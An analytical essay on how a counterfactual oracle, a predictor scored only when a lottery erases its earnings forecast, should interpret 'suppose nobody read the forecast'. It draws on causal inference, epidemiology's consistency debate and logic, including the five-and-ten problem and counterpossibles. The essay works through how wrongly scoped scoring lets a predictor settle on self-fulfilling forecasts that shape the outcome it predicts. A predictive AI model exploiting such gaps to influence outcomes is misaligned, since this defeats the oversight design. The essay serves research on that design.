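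Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, object that P_B leaves too much to the user. Their method instead looks for a single alternative that is close to the facts in both the observed variables and the background variables. But the user still has to choose how much weight to give closeness in the background variables. For a 24-year-old applicant whom a credit model rated high-risk on a loan of $4,308, the method suggests a loan of $4,087 with a weight of 1 and $3,736 with a weight of 1.2.

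For questions about influence, backtracking has the worse defect that it cannot distinguish a forecast's influence from the influence of whatever gets the forecast read. Suppose a colleague says that forecasts have no effect on the company, and that busy seasons both lead investors to read forecasts and add 1.8 to earnings. Her theory fits the records just as well as the theory that reading adds 1.8. Intervening to blank out the forecast in a busy season gives 6 if reading matters and 7.8 if she is right. Backtracking gives 6 either way, because it replaces the busy season with a quiet one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove more generally that if two models give the same outcomes for every setting of the background variables, they give the same backtracking answers, whatever P_B is. Backtracking therefore seems a poor way to define a world in which the forecast has no influence.

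Backtracking is still worth keeping despite this problem. Its inventors recommend it for diagnosis, where the question is what must have been different, and they argue that it should be easier to learn from data because it requires less knowledge of how the causes work. The 3.6 is the company's average over all quarters in which nobody read the forecast, so a system that learned from past records without being told why each forecast went unread would tend to give that answer.

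### Why a lottery makes the two readings agree

Without the power cut, only the lottery can hide a forecast. Supposing that nobody read the forecast, while keeping the laws, then means supposing a different draw. The draw affects only the message that readers receive, so the company earns 6 on average, as it does under do(M = blank). Every P_B that allows the draw to change now gives 6 as well, provided it keeps the other influences on earnings at their usual average.

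Fatemi and colleagues prove that if each variable in a model has its own background variable, and the observed facts determine the value of every background variable, one of the backtracking solutions always matches the result of an intervention. There may be many other solutions, though, and P_B still has to select the right one. The firing squad has no solution that matches an intervention because the first rifleman has no background variable of his own. If his rifle could jam at random, he alone could fail to shoot without violating the model's laws.

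In an appendix, von Kügelgen and colleagues add an imaginary switch to each equation. When the switch is in its normal position, the equation works as usual. In any other position, the switch sets the variable directly. Supposing that the switch was in another position, while keeping the rest of the background the same, gives exactly the same result as an intervention. An erasure lottery is a physical version of this switch, attached to the message.

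When the example includes the power cut again, the correct forecast depends on which unread answers are scored. A counterfactual oracle, scored only in erasures, should forecast 5.99, slightly below 6 because the power also fails in four of every thousand erased quarters. A predictor scored whenever its answer goes unread, for whatever reason, should forecast 3.6. The operator therefore has to record the draw itself, not just that nobody read the forecast.

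The two readings can disagree even with a lottery. Suppose the operator fixes the draws in January and some investors get hold of the list. In quarters marked for erasure, they hold back their orders in advance, and the company earns 5. Lewis's reading keeps the actual past, in which the list marked the quarter for a forecast and nobody held back, and changes only the outcome of the draw at the last moment, so the answer is 6. Backtracking also changes the list and the investors' behaviour, so the answer is 5. The company earns 5 in the erased quarters too, so a predictor trained on them would learn the backtracking answer. The readings would agree again if the operator drew the number after investors had placed their orders.

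A draw can also have side effects. If an erasure also cancels the company's call with investors, and the cancellation lowers the outcome by 0.4, then blanking the message while the call goes ahead gives 6, but changing the draw gives 5.6. One could say the cancellation is part of what it means for a forecast to go unread, in which case the message was the wrong thing to override. Different ways of erasing a forecast can therefore be different treatments.

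The last kind of failure occurs when nothing in the model could make the supposition true. If publication is automatic and the equations allow no faults, no setting of the background variables leaves the forecast unread. The supposition has probability zero, so backtracking gives no answer. The same difficulty affects the supposition that everyone read the forecast and it changed nothing, if the equations say that readers always react. An intervention still gives an answer, because it replaces the equation that rules out the supposition. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe a compromise by the philosopher Tyrus Fisher, who keeps the laws where some lawful history fits the supposition and otherwise makes as few interventions as possible. Suppositions that contradict mathematics are harder still, because there is no law of nature to break.

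### What people mean by the question

An operator who asks a question in ordinary language has not chosen between interventions and backtracking, so the predictor has to interpret the wording. Von Kügelgen and colleagues report that in psychology experiments by Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013), people were more likely to backtrack when the question explicitly asked about the causes of the supposed event, while most did not backtrack when it asked directly about the effects. Rips and Edwards (2013) found that people use the context, the exact wording and how deterministic the mechanism is to infer how the supposed event most likely came about, and then decide on that basis whether to backtrack.

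On that evidence, "What would the company have earned if nobody had read the forecast?" should usually refer to the world where it earns 6, because the question is about an effect. An operator who first asks how the forecast could have gone unread, and then asks about earnings, may unintentionally make people more likely to consider the world where it earns 3.6. Han, Jimenez-Leal and Sloman (2014) suggest that people prefer backtracking exactly when it makes the claim under discussion true. If so, someone who asserts "the company would have lost half its earnings" could change how people interpret the counterfactual just by asserting it.

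The asker's profession may also matter. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that historians backtrack, meaning that they look for a likely way the supposed event could have come about, without miracles. A historian asking why an old forecast went unread would think of the power cut first.

An operator can avoid some of this ambiguity by stating what must stay the same. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) uses this idea to define causes in any theory of counterfactuals, including Lewis's. Roughly, A caused B if both are true and there is some other true fact C such that, had A been false and C still true, B would have been false. In the paper's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Most people say Billy's throw did not break it. But if the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which neither of them throws, the bottle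 survives, and Billy's throw counts as a cause. Adding the actual background conditions to C rules this out, and adding only some of them allows limited backtracking.

Suppose the company needs earnings of 5 to pay its staff, and we want to know whether it could pay them only because people read the forecast. If the closest world without readers is the one with the power cut, the company earns 3 there, so the readers made the difference. If the power has to stay on, the company earns 6 and could have paid everyone anyway. An operator can add this condition by asking about a quarter in which nobody read the forecast and the power stayed on. The answer is then 6 whether or not the predictor backtracks. But the operator has to think of every such condition. A strike at the newspaper that prints the forecasts, or a scandal that put investors off reading them, could still change the answer unless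 the question excludes it.

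## Causal inference: the many ways for a forecast to have no effect

An operator who asks what the company would earn if nobody read the forecast can exclude power cuts and strikes one at a time, but it isn't clear when the list of exclusions is complete. Epidemiologists have argued since 2008 about the same difficulty with the question of whether obesity shortens life.

### Whether obesity shortens life

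Many studies have used records of people's weights and deaths to estimate a strong effect of obesity on mortality. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) argued that the causal question in these studies was not well defined. Obesity is usually measured by body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Someone can reach an index of 20 by exercising, eating less or falling ill, and their chance of dying might differ in each case. So "the death rate if everyone had an index of 20" is not a single number unless we specify how everyone reached it. Hernán and Taubman concluded that the studies violated consistency, because the outcome for a given weight depended on how the weight came about.

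Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) reject Hernán and Taubman's view in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, but illustrate it well with made-up figures. Exercise might prevent 100,000 deaths among obese people, dieting 50,000, both together 120,000, and liposuction none. On Hernán and Taubman's view, each of these is a proper causal claim, but "obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year" is not.

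The economist John DiNardo made a similar argument using a real case, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *John DiNardo hates Freakonomics* (2008). People who took the weight-loss drug Redux developed heart problems, and the consensus was that the drug's side effects had caused them, not the weight loss. DiNardo thought it more intelligible to discuss the effect of Redux, or of exercise, than "the effect of obesity".

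Hernán returned to the subject in *Does Water Kill?* (2016). People can die from drowning or from lack of water, so the title's question has no useful answer until someone specifies the amount of water and who does what with it.

### Pearl's reply

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do notation, thinks this confuses a condition with the means of producing it. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he describes do(obesity = x) as a minimal change in which nature sets a person's obesity to x and leaves everything else alone, especially the processes in the body that respond to obesity. Diet and exercise are clumsy substitutes for that change, and their side effects are not effects of obesity itself.

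Pearl's best example is tyre pressure. Nobody can change it without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, and each of those may have effects of its own. It still makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Pearl adds that, by Hernán and Taubman's criterion, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, and it would be hard to explain why doctors measure it.

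Pearl also denies that these studies could violate consistency, because in a structural causal model consistency is a theorem. In a quarter when the company's message was already blank, the intervention do(M = blank) changes nothing, so the potential outcome equals what the company actually earned.

The theorem holds regardless of why the message is blank, but the reason can still have side effects. Suppose the system refused to answer, and the refusal frightened investors, so that the company earned 5 instead of 6. The potential outcome for that quarter is 5, as the theorem requires, but only because the model's background variable U includes this fear, which lowers earnings by 1. If most blank messages come from refusals, they tend to coincide with low values of U, and average earnings over blank quarters fall below the result of do(M = blank). This is confounding in Pearl's framework,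 while Hernán and Taubman would call it a failure of consistency. Either way, the average doesn't measure the effect of the missing figure by itself.

Pearl wants that number for a practical reason. His 2015 blog post of almost the same title compares two imaginary findings, one that an extra unit of obesity shortens life by 20 years and the other that it shortens life by 0.1 years. Neither refers to any treatment, but the first would justify an expensive search for ways to reduce weight, even ways with some side effects, while the second would justify calling off the search. Likewise, he says, researchers study how smoking affects cancer, even though governments can control only things like cigarette advertising, because the effect of smoking is stable across societies and the effect of advertising is not.

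### How much has to be specified

Vandenbroucke and colleagues objected to Hernán and Taubman's standard on different grounds, doubting that anyone could meet it. If "obesity" is too vague because people can change their weight in several ways, so is "an hour of strenuous exercise a day", since running, cycling and boxing may affect mortality differently. Running divides into sprinting and middle-distance running, and sprinting into 100 metres and 200 metres. Nobody can know whether these distinctions matter without first finding out what each kind of running does, which is itself a causal question.

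They also gave a counterexample. High blood pressure has several causes, and drugs lower it by several mechanisms, but lowering it generally helps, whichever drug is used. Specifying the drug would therefore be a waste of effort.

Part of the dispute was about whether an intervention must be something people can carry out. Defenders of the potential-outcomes approach said it need only be well defined. In their reply to critics, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) said they had never claimed that an intervention logically had to be feasible, and asked what makes one well defined.

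VanderWeele (2018), in *On Well-defined Hypothetical Interventions in the Potential Outcomes Framework*, calls an intervention that sets X to x well defined for an outcome Y if, for every individual in the population, the state X = x, the state of the rest of the universe and the laws of nature together fix a single value of Y, or a single probability distribution over its values. The intervention can be purely imaginary. The letter's appendix gives the example of a genetic variant that nobody can yet alter. It is fairly easy to imagine only that variant being different, but harder to imagine a town being at 30 degrees instead of 40 with nothing else changed, because the wind, the air pressure and the temperature in the next town might also have to differ, and the outcome could depend on which of them did.

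An action can still be poorly defined even if a person can carry it out. For example, "the patient takes pill A" is ambiguous if taking it in the morning has a different result from taking it in the evening.

VanderWeele considers his definition roughly equivalent to Pearl's if the state X = x is specific enough. Pearl disagrees about the town. He would cut the temperature off from its usual causes, hold the wind and air pressure at their actual values, change only the temperature and see what followed.

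Under VanderWeele's definition, the endless splitting stops when further detail no longer changes the outcome. But finding that point takes the causal knowledge that Vandenbroucke and colleagues said was missing, so researchers have to use judgement. Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues (2025), in *Inconsistent consistency*, evaluate how applied epidemiological research handles the consistency assumption. The study *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective* averages over different traditions, congregation sizes and styles of ritual, and concedes that even an unbiased average of this kind is hard to interpret. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* goes further, reporting a strong argument that no exposure in epidemiology satisfies consistency in the strictest sense, and recommends stating openly which versions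 an estimate mixes together.

### Three ways to leave a forecast unread

This dispute is about health, but the case of forecasts seems closely analogous. "Nobody acted on the forecast" describes a state, like having a body mass index of 20, that several different events can produce. An operator might delete the forecast and tell users, the forecast might arrive after everyone has placed their orders, or the system might refuse the request.

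Investors could respond differently to each. Those who expect a forecast any day may keep buying while they wait for it, and those who receive a refusal may again take it as a warning. With invented figures:

| How the forecast went unread | Share of unread forecasts | Company earns | Difference from publishing a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted, and users told | 0.5 | 6 | −1.8 |
| Delivered too late | 0.3 | 7 | −0.8 |
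| Request refused | 0.2 | 5 | −2.8 |

The average is

0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.1.

The average profit across unread answers, 6.1, matches none of the three cases. It is 0.1 too high after a deletion, 0.9 too low after a delay and 1.1 too high after a refusal. An analyst could still report it as the company's "no-effect profit", and a predictor scored on every unread answer would learn it, as with the power cuts.

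The average can also change when investors respond to a published forecast, a deletion and a refusal exactly as they did before. Suppose the operator stops sending late forecasts and refuses those requests instead. Half of all unread forecasts are then deletions and half are refusals, so the no-effect profit falls to 5.5 and the apparent benefit of publishing a 6 rises from 1.7 to 2.3.

Choosing at random which forecasts go unread doesn't fix this by itself. If the staff still choose how each one goes unread, and do so in the proportions above, the average over the quarters with unread forecasts is still 6.1. Randomization makes those quarters otherwise typical, but deletion, delay and refusal are still different treatments.

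VanderWeele interprets such a figure, under certain assumptions, as an average of the effects of the different versions of the exposure, weighted by how common each version is among the people exposed. He warns that those assumptions are hard to assess when nobody knows which version each person had. Suppose the system refuses mainly in weak quarters, when the company would have earned 5 even after a deletion. Then the refusals did no harm, and the 5 in the table reflects the weak quarters. An analyst who knows only that the forecasts went unread can't distinguish this from a case where the refusals reduced earnings.

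Pearl's framework does not reduce the three cases to one number either. Pearl treats an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" as a supposition that covers several alternatives, so it gives a range of values unless further assumptions narrow it. "Suppose the forecast had been deleted, delayed or refused" therefore gives a range from 5 to 7. Getting 6.1 requires the further assumption that the three cases would occur in their usual proportions.

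### When the versions can be pooled

Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, give a formal condition for ignoring the differences between versions. Let X be the exposure, Y the outcome, and U the causes of X. If U affects Y only through X, the model is

X = f_X(U), Y = f_Y(X, ξ),

where ξ stands for everything else that affects Y. Every setting of U that produces X = x then has the same effect on Y as do(X = x), because U doesn't appear in the second equation. Now suppose that some cause of X, called W, also affects Y directly:

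X = f_X(U, W), Y = f_Y(X, W, ξ).

Two settings of W can produce the same X but different outcomes, so the version matters. Etievant and Viallon think this is usually the case for obesity and cancer, since diet and exercise may affect cancer risk apart from their effect on weight.

For the company, X is the figure that investors have when they place their orders, and W is what happens to the forecast. If deletion, delay and refusal mattered only because they left investors without a figure, the company would earn the same amount in all three cases, and the analyst could pool them. The table shows that the amounts differ. In a simple additive model, going from a published 6 to no figure costs the company 1.8 in every case. Delay then adds 1, refusal subtracts another 1, and deletion has no further effect. The effect of do(X = no figure) is −1.8, which is the whole effect of a deletion but only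 part of the effect of a delay or a refusal.

The 6.1 is close to 6 only by luck, because delays and refusals push earnings in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, discusses a medical case with the same structure. Total cholesterol consists mainly of two types, one that protects against heart disease and one that promotes it. Suppose a trial uses diet to keep one group's total at a medium level and another's high, and the medium group has 20% less heart disease. This doesn't reveal the effect of total cholesterol, because the same total can contain different amounts of each type. Dong concludes that whether an intervention is well defined depends on which effect the researcher is after. Total cholesterol may be a poor variable for studying heart disease but acceptable for studying something else.

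Pooling can also be safe when the question is less precise. VanderWeele points out that an intervention may be ambiguous for a patient's exact blood pressure but not for whether it is above 130. Similarly, if the company needs earnings of 5 to pay its staff, and nothing else disturbs its earnings, the answer to "could it have paid its staff without the forecast?" is yes in all three cases. If it needed 5.5, the answer would be no after a refusal and yes in the other two cases.

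Applied researchers use a rougher version of the same test. *Opportunities, challenges and future perspectives for target trial emulation in critical care* considers when to let patients on a ventilator do more of their own breathing. Doctors can do this by changing the machine's mode, lowering its set breathing rate or reducing sedation. The article allows averaging over these methods if they give comparable results, or at least not opposing ones. If the results would differ meaningfully, it recommends a narrower definition, such as a single method. To check whether they differ, researchers can ask experts or analyse each method separately. An operator who logged why each forecast went unread could likewise analyse each reason separately, and would find 6, 7 and 5.

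Sometimes the asker wants the mixture. An accountant estimating what the company will earn over the next 40 unread forecasts should use 6.1, provided that the proportions of deletions, delays and refusals stay the same. The same figure is a poor estimate for the quarter in which the operator has just refused a request.

### Unread by whom

The figures so far assume that if one person doesn't read a forecast, nobody does. In practice, one investor may miss it while her neighbour reads it and buys shares. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. *Comparing standard and technology-assisted peer-delivered CBT for perinatal depression* gives the example of group therapy, in which one woman's large improvement may help the others to improve. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* states that consistency implies no interference,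 no hidden versions of the treatment and no effect from simply being in a study. The last condition matters when people know they may be denied an answer.

Suppose the company has 100 investors. Each contributes 0.06 to its earnings without a forecast and 0.078 after reading a forecast of 6, so the totals are still 6 and 7.8. If one investor doesn't read the forecast and the other 99 do, the company earns 7.782. So the answer to "what would the company have earned if the forecast had had no effect?" is 7.782 if "no effect" means no effect on this investor and 6 if it means no effect on anyone.

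"No effect" could refer to this user, to this question, or to everyone and every answer from which they could work out the forecast. An operator who doesn't specify this scope leaves out something worth 1.8. The scope has to cover questions as well as people, because published forecasts of sales and costs would reveal a hidden forecast of earnings.

Interference can also bias a properly randomized experiment. Suppose the operator shows a forecast of 6 to a random half of the investors and compares the two groups. If nobody talks, readers contribute 0.018 more each, and multiplying by 100 gives the correct effect of 1.8. But if a quarter of the other group hear the figure from readers and act on it, that group's average contribution rises from 0.06 to 0.0645. The difference shrinks to 0.0135 and the estimate to 1.35, a quarter below the correct effect. Methods that allow for such spillovers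 exist, as *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes, but they require information about who influences whom.

For a counterfactual oracle, the wrong scope does more damage than that. Suppose each investor has a separate 1% lottery, and the operator scores the predictor's answer whenever it is hidden from at least one of them. Most of the others will have read it. From the point of view of an investor who didn't, an average of 98.01% of all investors did, so a correct answer a must satisfy

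a = 0.0199 × 6 + 0.9801 × (4.2 + 0.6a).

The solution is about 10.28, close to the self-consistent forecast of 10.5 and far from 6. The answer again affects the outcome used to score it. If a single draw hides the answer from everyone, the solution is 6 again.

### A protocol or a model

On Hernán's view, a question about the no-influence world needs a protocol. *Causal Inference* (2024), his textbook with James Robins, treats consistency in two steps, first defining the counterfactual outcome and then linking it to the observed data. It then turns to the "target trial", the experiment that an observational study tries to imitate. A protocol for the company might require one random draw each quarter, after investors have asked their question, with a 1% chance of erasing the forecast. To erase it, the operator would delete it before anyone sees it, post a fixed notice that gives no reason,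 and withhold every answer that would reveal the figure. Other firms would continue to publish as usual. The outcome would be the company's audited earnings for that quarter. Anyone who found a remaining ambiguity that changed the earnings would have to add a line to the protocol to resolve it.

The protocol gives no figure for a quarter in which the server fails and nobody posts a notice. Treating that quarter like an erasure assumes that investors don't care about the difference, which the protocol can't establish.

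On Pearl's view, the question needs a model of how earnings respond to the message. Given that model, do(M = blank) has a definite result, whether or not anyone could blank the message without changing anything else. If the model also includes notices, delays and refusals, it can give separate results for each of them and for combinations nobody has tried. But evidence for its equation for blank messages would normally come from quarters in which somebody withheld a forecast in a particular way, and the model's builders would have to remove the effects of the method correctly.

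Pearl's argument also covers less than it may appear to. It shows that "the message was blank" can have a definite effect even if we don't say why the message was blank. But "the forecast had no effect" doesn't specify what the message was. It fits both of the earlier readings, with earnings of 6 and of 4.2, and someone has to choose between them before applying Pearl's method. An AI told only to suppose that its answer had no effect has been given neither a protocol nor a model, so it will have to supply one itself.

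Pearl suggests a way to make a real intervention resemble his ideal one. In a comment under his blog post, he imagines a crowd that steps right or left when its leader raises a hand. The leader normally takes his cue from a thermometer and a barometer. If we persuade him to raise his right hand, the crowd might react to our persuasion as well as to the hand, so Pearl has us whisper. The crowd then responds as it always does, because it doesn't care why the hand went up. Withholding a forecast is harder to hide, since investors who expect a figure will notice that it is missing. The operator would have to send a dummy figure, which has an effect of its own, or make missing figures so routine that nobody wonders about them.

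Hernán and Pearl could both endorse the erasure lottery, but they would use its results differently. In the earlier case, each erasure also cancels the company's call with investors, and the company earns 5.6 in erased quarters. Hernán would count the cancelled call as part of the protocol, so 5.6 would be the correct answer for that protocol. Pearl would treat 5.6 as evidence about do(M = blank) and add back the 0.4 lost to the cancellation. An operator who will keep cancelling the call with every erasure should plan for 5.6. An investor who wants to know how much of the company's income depends on people reading the forecast should use 6.

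## Logic: supposing that a deterministic predictor had answered differently

A lottery, a clerk or a server fault can erase a forecast, so it makes sense to ask what the company earns when that happens. It is harder to make sense of the predictor giving a different forecast, because the predictor is a deterministic program, which always returns the same output for the same input. If the program returns 6 for this quarter's data, that is a mathematical fact, like 5 + 7 = 12, and it could be checked by hand.

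A request to suppose that the answer had no effect, or a different one, can therefore mean at least three things:

- Nobody reads the answer. This concerns the channel between the program and its readers. The program still returns 6, so no mathematics has to change.
- The program returns 9 instead of 6. This contradicts a mathematical fact.
- The program returns nothing, wherever anyone runs it. This contradicts the same fact, and the contradiction affects every place that uses the program, including other firms.

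If a damaged chip makes a machine print 9, the machine has failed to run the program, which still returns 6. The program would still return 6 if every machine were switched off, just as 5 + 7 would still be 12 if every school closed. Many language models choose their words partly at random, but the random numbers count as part of the input. Such a model could have answered 9 if some other draw leads to 9, and supposing a different draw involves no contradiction.

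### Why the usual methods fail

Someone who knows that the program returns 6 assigns probability 0 to its returning 9. The probability that the company earns 7, given that the program returns 9, is then 0/0. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that standard probability theory makes this hard to avoid for a system that reasons about itself. The theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so a system that knows its own code should already know its own output.

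Probability theory gives no answer here, and classical logic doesn't single one out, because it counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. Since the program does not return 9, "if the program returns 9, the company earns 9.6" and "if the program returns 9, the company earns nothing" are both true.

Soares and Fallenstein show in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* how this can mislead an algorithm that chooses between actions by looking for proofs. The actions High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. Someone asks the algorithm which action would be best for a program that always returns Low. The algorithm looks for a way to get 3 and happens to try Medium before High. It can prove that the program never returns Medium, so it can also prove that returning Medium leads to 3, and it recommends Medium.

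### A program that takes 5 instead of 10

A program that reasons about itself can make a similar mistake, and its own choice then makes the faulty reasoning correct. In the "five-and-ten" problem, as Demski and Garrabrant describe it, a program A must return either 5 or 10. A second program U, representing the rest of the world, gives A a reward equal to the number it returns.

A spends some time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5, U pays x, and if A returns 10, U pays y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. One would expect it to return 10, since 10 pays more.

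Let P be the statement "if A returns 5, U pays 5, and if A returns 10, U pays 0".

1. Suppose A finds a proof of P. Since 5 is more than 0, A returns 5.
2. U then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its condition is false.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the mathematical theory that A uses is strong enough to prove this.
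5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a theory that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. So P has a proof. Given enough time, A finds it and returns 5.

A returns 5 because it has proved that returning 10 would pay nothing, and the proof is valid only because A returns 5. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof contains no error.

The same could happen to a predictor that picks its forecast by proving what each possible forecast would score. It could settle on a bad forecast after proving that the good one would score worse.

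Two online comments dispute how much the problem shows. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* suggests that the argument may confuse whether a proof exists with whether the program finds it in a particular search. Demski and Garrabrant do require a long enough search, and a program that stops early returns 10. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the problem to using the logician's "if" in place of the counterfactual "if", and describes the limits of that substitution as unsurprising. That diagnosis seems right, but it does not explain what the counterfactual "if" means when the condition is mathematically impossible.

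Changing the order of the search helps in some cases. If A accepts any proof about the payoffs of the two choices and looks for short proofs first, it returns 10, because the true payoffs are very easy to prove. But if U computes the same payoffs in a more complicated way, the misleading proof may be shorter.

Soares and Fallenstein report a better result for their own algorithm, which looks first for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome. When the algorithm evaluates its own choice, it gets the best outcome that it can prove to be attainable. If it could prove that it would never take some action, it could also prove that this action led to the best outcome, and it would then take an action that it had proved to lead there. So either it gets the best outcome or there is no action that it can prove it won't take, in which case the problem can't arise. The result requires a device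 that can tell whether a proof exists, which no ordinary computer can do in general. It also depends on proofs of definite outcomes, which rarely exist for something as uncertain as a company's earnings.

### Learning about answers the program never gives

No program can be certain of its hardware, so a program might give some small probability to returning an unusual answer. The conditional probability then exists, but it may be useless. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that always goes left because it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) adds that, supposing it took the better action, such a program would pay to have itself reset. Similarly, if the company's machine prints 9 only when its power supply is failing, conditioning on a 9 backtracks to that failure, and the company's average earnings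 after a 9 mostly reflect power failures.

A stronger fix is to make the program occasionally choose at random, so that every choice sometimes happens. The program must not be able to predict when it will choose at random, or it can treat the random choices as a separate kind of case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Even then it may learn the wrong thing. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might pay off, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but an applicant whose policy is to steal doesn't get the job.

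*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It uses something like a betting market, in which traders with a good record gain influence over the prices. Such a system can have the program's code without having worked out its output, so it can still treat a return of 9 as possible. But refuted statements have probability zero in the limit, and nothing guarantees that probabilities conditional on them will be sensible. The paper lists this as an open question.

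*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how such a market could fail at the five-and-ten problem. Suppose one trader holds most of the money. The trader bets correctly on what the program will get if it takes 5, and bets that it will get very little if it takes 10. The program reads the prices and takes 5. The market then cancels the bets about taking 10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same next time.

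A reader suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the probability of each choice above some minimum. Another reader replied that this wouldn't cost the first trader anything, because only actually taking 10 would settle the bets. According to a separate reply, a market that was always consistent with what had already been proved would handle this example, but not the harder problems people want such a market for.

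Random choices would settle the bets, but the post describes a case where they mislead the program. The program gets a small reward for taking 10 and a much larger one if the market predicts that it will take 5. The market can't foresee the random choices, so they never change its prediction. When the program chooses at random, taking 10 always earns slightly more than taking 5, so it learns to take 10 and misses the larger reward.

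An erasure lottery avoids the problem of unsettled bets because erased quarters do occur, and a trader with false beliefs about them loses money. But a program that returns 6 on certain data will never return 9 on the same data, so no quarter can settle a bet about what would happen if it did.

### Whether impossible suppositions have answers

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. On the usual theory, from Lewis and others, every counterpossible is true. There are no possible worlds in which the program returns 9, so there are none in which it returns 9 and the company fails to earn a million.

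*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) defends the opposing view that some counterpossibles are false. It uses an example from the philosopher Daniel Nolan: if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. Squaring the circle is impossible, but the sentence still seems false, because the children would never have heard about it.

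Their theory adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. An impossible world can contain almost any combination of statements. For example, it can contain "it is raining and it is not raining" without containing "it is Tuesday". They can also add a rule that excludes impossible worlds whenever the supposition is possible, so that suppositions about unread forecasts work as before.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that examples like Nolan's fail when examined closely. Suppose someone answers 11 when asked for 5 + 7. It seems true that if 5 + 7 were 13, they would still have been wrong, and false that they would have been right. But Williamson argues that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more subtractions would make 0 equal to 1, so a person with no right answers would have one right answer. By the same reasoning, if a program that returns 6 returned 9, then 6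 would equal 9 and 0 would equal 3, so a company that earned nothing would have earned 3.

Berto and colleagues reply that the context determines which facts stay fixed. Williamson keeps the rules of subtraction but gives up a sum that follows from ordinary arithmetic. Mathematicians keep such rules in proofs by contradiction, for example when they say that if there were a largest prime p, then p! + 1 would be both prime and composite. People discussing somebody's wrong answer needn't keep them. An engineer who asks what would happen if the program returned 9 would normally keep all of arithmetic except the fact that this code returns 6.

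In *Counterpossibles*, Williamson attributes the intuitions against his view to a fallible rule of thumb, by which anyone who accepts "if A, then B" automatically rejects "if A, then not B". Berto and colleagues answer with cases in which people don't follow the rule. It seems true that if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining, and also true that it would not be raining. But it seems false that, on the same supposition, it would be Tuesday, and also false that it would not be Tuesday.

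Torza argues in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) that the heuristic need not give wrong verdicts under a weaker assumption about how people judge inconsistent pairs. The argument is compatible with Williamson's view that all counterpossibles are true.

Computer scientists also appear to use such conditionals when they say that a solution to one unsolvable problem would solve another. The philosopher Jenny argues that understanding these claims requires some counterpossibles to be false. *The counterpossibles of science* replies that people can learn something by reasoning from an impossible assumption even if every such conditional is true. *Against Vacuism* argues that not every such conditional is true, because people always drop some background assumptions to make room for a supposition and should do the same in mathematics.

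Berto and colleagues seem to have the better account of what engineers mean. But their theory doesn't determine what the company would earn if the program returned 9. It allows an impossible world for every earnings figure, so someone still has to decide which facts to keep. If another firm runs the same program, they also have to decide whether that firm's answer changes too.

### Changing the computation instead of the message

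Soares and Fallenstein argue that if we suppose one program had answered differently, we should also suppose that any identical program had, because identical algorithms give identical outputs. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs that have no contact. Each program either cooperates or defects. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

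Two identical deterministic programs playing a prisoner's dilemma make the same move. Each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so they should cooperate. An ordinary intervention favors defecting because it changes one program's move and leaves the other's alone. If the other program cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, but this comparison includes impossible outcomes in which the programs make different moves.

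Soares and Fallenstein therefore consider adding the shared computation to the causal graph as a single variable, with an arrow to each program's move. Intervening on that variable changes both moves together. Functional decision theory, a later proposal, works this way.

Nobody has a general method for drawing such a graph. The system would have to recognise its own algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. It would also have to handle an opponent that copies its move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, and programs whose outputs resemble its own although they never refer to it. Soares and Fallenstein are unsure whether a satisfactory general method exists, or even whether it is meaningful to ask which laws of logic would fail. Functional decision theory doesn't remove this difficulty, because it needs the graph as an input.

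### When another firm runs the same program

In the company example, the graph is easy to draw. Suppose another firm runs our predictor's program on the same data and publishes the answer. Investors respond to that answer as they would to ours, and seeing the same figure twice has no extra effect. The lottery has erased our answer. What the company earns depends on how we treat the copy:

| What happens to the copy's answer | Company earns |
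|---|---|
| The lottery erases it too | 6 |
| It stays at 6, whatever our program returns | 7.8 |
| It is always the same as ours | 10.5 |

In the last row, investors read the program's answer from the other firm, so the only correct answer is the self-consistent 10.5. The company earns 10.5 whether both firms publish the figure or the lottery erases only ours.

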